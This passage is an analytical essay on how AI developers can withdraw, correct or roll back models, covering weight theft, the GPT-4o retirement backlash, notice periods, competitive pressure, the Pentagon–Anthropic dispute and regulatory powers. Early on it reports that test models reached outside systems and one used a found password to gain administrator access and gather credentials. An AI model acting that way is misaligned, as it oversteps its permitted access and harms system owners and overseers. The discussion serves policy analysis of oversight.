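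After a theft, the developer can warn the authorities and strengthen the safeguards on its own service. If the thief posts the weights online, hosting sites can remove them, though takedowns have the same limits as for any other copy. None of this recovers the thief's copy, so most of the protection has to come before the theft.

Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the pretraining delay Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing was meant to improve its defences against such theft. Strengthening them before pretraining makes sense because a training run regularly saves copies of the weights, so there is something worth stealing well before the model is finished. Anthropic warns in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Accepting those risks shows that Anthropic took the threat of theft seriously, but not whether the new defences would stop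 a well-funded government.

Those defences also have to work against the company's own AI agents. According to the filing, as reported by Hindustan Times, four Anthropic models reached outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. One found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of someone else's system and then collected more credentials. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape oversight, and the report does not mention any attempt to copy weights. But an agent that uses whatever passwords it finds could open a store of weights as easily as any other system, so the developer should keep passwords for the weights where no agent can read them.

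## Pressure on the developer from users, rivals and governments

A developer that guards its weights well and can replace every copy of its model still has to decide to replace them. Users, customers and rivals can make that decision harder, and a government can sometimes take it away from the developer.

### The fight over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users got no notice period. Once an account had GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models. It had also admitted a few days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency in users.

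The protest began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, others complained that they had built their work around the old model, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Altman gave way the next day. By 12 August every paying user had GPT-4o back, and he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used in their work.

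OpenAI then tried to limit the harm while keeping the model. In September 2025 the company began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This angered many of the same people.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) says that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, company officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason the announcement left out. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at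 least one case, killed someone.

The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal's report suggests hundreds of thousands. The total used to calculate the percentage also includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even subscribers had to select it from a submenu for each new chat.

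This time OpenAI did not back down, although the protest was larger. Wu's count of posts peaked around the February retirement, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. But most users had moved on, and the lawsuits had made keeping the model expensive. Lawyers for the plaintiffs say their cases forced the decision. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o only for subscribers in August, so fewer people stood to lose it in February.

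It is hard to say whether the roughly six months between the two removals left users better off. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, says GPT-4o was involved in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Nobody has counted how many people it helped or harmed. The August removal was a bad way to correct the model either way. People who relied on it for emotional support lost it overnight, and the backlash then brought it back for longer than a planned retirement might have taken.

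### How attachment gets in the way

Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Protest in the language of rights was more common in posts that complained about losing the choice of model, and Lai calls this loss of choice a key catalyst. Lai acknowledges that the study can only show an association, but it suggests that OpenAI might have met less resistance if it had let people switch in their own time.

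Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Few posts were mainly about finding an alternative. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese, including one from a user who had cried all morning.

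These statements all come from people who chose to post. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and Wu searched for a hashtag that protesters used, so neither study shows how common such attachment is among ordinary users. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to categorize the posts. Still, in both studies many protesters valued a relationship, which a better score on a coding test does not replace.

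*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Such a model can become hard to correct without any wish to survive. OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. Those preferences probably helped to produce the model's flattery, which needed correcting, as well as the users' affection for it, which made correction difficult. A developer that trains on users' approval should therefore expect users to defend its most flattering models most strongly.

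Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users went beyond protest and were trying to build their own versions of GPT-4o, using the API and the original model's answers as training material. A home-made copy might be a poor imitation, but OpenAI can't correct it. The official model also stayed available to API customers, and will shut down for them in January 2027, eleven months after ChatGPT's users lost it.

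### Notice periods

Businesses that build on a model get more warning of its retirement than people who chat with it. OpenAI sets minimum notice periods for its API and emails customers who are actively using a model that is due to be retired.

| Kind of API model | Minimum notice | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, closes 11 December |
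| Specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: announced 10 November 2026, closes 10 February 2027 |
| Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-Cyber: announced 5 November 2026, closes 1 February 2027 |

Customers need this time to run their own requests through the replacement, compare the answers, speed and cost, and fix whatever breaks. OpenAI advises against using preview models for critical work unless the customer can switch to another model quickly.

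OpenAI exempts safety and compliance concerns from its six-month promise, which would be dangerous if it applied to a model that had started giving out weapons instructions. The exemption is necessary, but the policy does not define those concerns. If a model miscalculated one invoice in 500, for example, nobody would be in physical danger. An accountant who had adapted to the model's other quirks might want the full six months, but the accountant's clients would prefer a quick repair. OpenAI could warn customers at once and offer the corrected version alongside the old one, so that each business could weigh the fault against the work of switching.

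A contract can settle some of this beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may be sued for restricting a model if it has not reserved the right to do so, and suggest compensating customers for interruptions with refunds or credit. A contract protects the developer better than it protects anyone else. If it requires a clinic to keep a backup and the clinic doesn't, the developer may owe nothing for an interruption, but patients still lose the service.

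### What it costs to be the only one

O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways a correction hurts the developer. The developer loses income while the model is down, and its reputation suffers when other companies' products that rely on it stop working. Customers who switch to a rival during a long outage may never return, and a less careful rival can keep selling a model with the same fault. The developer may also doubt that withdrawing an ability will achieve much, because an open-weight model could soon offer it.

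Suppose two developers discover the same fault in their models. If both withdraw them for a month, each loses 2% of its customers. If only one does, it loses 15%, most of them to the other. Either company might accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety, but neither knows what the other will do, and one that keeps selling while the other withdraws stands to gain customers. A rule requiring both to withdraw would limit each company's loss to 2%. O'Brien and colleagues hoped in 2023 that industry bodies could agree on a common response, and thought that competition between countries might require an international one.

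Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with a third version that dropped the pledge (Anthropic, 2026). In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted by Semafor said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

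The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI thinks admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise the company would break, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

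That seems a fair judgement, but it is a large concession. A pledge to pause is only useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, because a company doesn't need a pledge to do what is easy. If Anthropic dropped the pledge because competition had made it too hard to keep, the pledge failed in the situation it was written for.

### What made waiting affordable

Nine months later Anthropic postponed the training of its next model anyway, and by then OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies kept selling their existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer can give up a future product much more easily than it can withdraw one that people pay for every month.

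Anthropic also had money. It had raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, completed 11 days before it announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, so the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, but they plainly didn't punish the company for it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 staff to safety work, which a business short of cash would struggle to do.

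The six-week delay still had a competitive downside. Amodei wrote in his essay that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks of work may mean losing as much progress as losing twelve would have a year before.

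Amodei believes that competition can also make AI companies more cautious. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi likes the recruiting effect but thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, since it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

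The late-2026 delays therefore show that rich companies near the front can hold a model back. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were running out of money, had one product and was three months behind. Such a company has the most to gain from skipping a correction, and a voluntary delay by Anthropic does not oblige it to make one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

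Governments can also press a developer to drop its restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 3 March, after talks had failed, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the department wanted to stop all military suppliers from contracting with Anthropic, so a manufacturer that sold parts to the army might have had to give up Claude.

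The courts divided over it:

- In March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked one designation. She called it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as quoted in Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.
- On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, though it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue.
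- On 27 August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios expected the government to appeal.

In early September Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Anthropic was still designated a risk. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* presents this as defiance of the court ruling, but he may have meant the second designation, which Anthropic was still fighting in Washington. The court victory also didn't bring the department back as a customer. Lin's ruling does not require the department to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June.

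O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on use among the basic tools of correction, and this dispute shows how much a developer can lose by imposing one on a government. Lin drew a sensible distinction, since the department may choose another supplier but may not punish one for disagreeing. But Anthropic could afford months of litigation in two courts. A smaller developer might have removed the limits in the first week, and the public might never have learned that they existed.

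The same administration made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June. It had pushed for fewer limits on its own use of Claude and then imposed stricter limits on its use by foreigners. The two positions are compatible if the government wanted to decide for itself who may use a model and for what.

### Powers to block, withdraw and reverse

That June order relied on export controls, which were designed to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to fixing a fault in a model. Some laws address models more directly. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

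The words "withdraw" and "recall" come from the regulation of physical products, and they fit a hosted model well enough. The provider can switch the model off for European users within hours, though it may keep serving everyone else. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve far less, because existing copies would still work.

Amodei lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. They are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Disclosure can embarrass a company into correcting a model, but it doesn't give officials the power to order a correction. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Amodei, it recommends placing outside evaluators in AI companies. These evaluators might notice a fault but couldn't force anyone to act on it.

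In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares advanced models to airliners and proposes a stronger measure, a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed". The power would cover only those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

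His list covers blocking a release but doesn't explain how officials would reverse one. An airline can simply ground its planes, but a developer can't arrange everything a rollback needs on the afternoon the order arrives. If officials have the power to order a rollback, developers therefore need a duty to prepare for one.

California nearly created a similar duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability, before training began, to promptly shut down those models and any altered copies under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because he feared that lawmakers would guess wrongly about future risks and impose pointless requirements on companies. That is a good argument against many rules but a weak one against this kind, because a developer that can restore last month's model can use that ability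 against flattery, fraud or a fault nobody foresaw.

O'Brien and colleagues were unsure whether regulation could require developers to keep control over access to high-risk models, and wanted more research on it. Compliance would be simple to test for hosted models. An inspector could ask a company to move 1% of its traffic to the previous version on an ordinary day, and time the switch. For open models, the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, which is a much larger decision and deserves its own debate.

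### When the channel carries a bad change

The same features that make a hosted model easy to repair also make it easy to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues mention the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers took over a software company's trusted update process and sent malicious code to thousands of customers, who installed it because they were following standard security advice to keep their software updated. Someone who gained control of an AI developer's release system could likewise change the model for every user overnight. A corrigible model would not prevent this, because it accepts changes that arrive through the approved channel.

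People with authorized access to the channel could also misuse it. An executive could have the model recommend the company's other products. A government could demand that it answer questions about an election differently, or help with surveillance that it used to refuse. These changes would be harder to detect than a withdrawal. Users knew within minutes when Fable 5 disappeared, but they might not notice if a model began to slightly favor the ruling party, because it would still answer every question. Even an announced change can be confusing. When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, users had to work out from the tone of the replies whether they were still talking to the model they had chosen.

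It helps to separate the power to stop a model from the power to change it. An official who can only suspend a model, or order a return to a version that outsiders have already tested, can bring about only a few outcomes, while one who can order new behaviour can bring about countless others. A government could still abuse the narrower power by suspending a model just before an election because it disliked the model's answers, or by ordering a return to a version that lacked some inconvenient safeguard. But people could see that the government had acted and challenge the decision in court, as Anthropic did over the supply-chain label.

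Amodei worries about the same concentration of power and concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very capable AI. For autonomous weapons, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold the off-switch, so that the people giving the orders aren't the only ones who can stop the weapons. A similar division would suit a public model, with the developer making changes, an outside body testing them, and a court able to review any order from the government.

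Outsiders can check some of this without taking part in every decision. A developer could publish a fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the weights and the system prompt that changes if anyone alters either. An auditor inside the company could then confirm that the version serving the public is the one that passed its tests. This would expose a hacker's secret change, but not a bad change that the company had approved and fingerprinted. The auditor would therefore also have to compare how the old and new versions behave, including on political questions, which a test for weapons knowledge would not cover.

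Each extra signature slows the response to an emergency, though. If the team leader in O'Brien and colleagues' overnight case had needed a judge's approval to shut the model down, the fault might have continued until midday. Delay matters much less for changes and restarts, where waiting a day usually does little harm. A sensible rule would let one person on duty stop the model, but require several people from different organisations to agree before anyone alters or restarts it.
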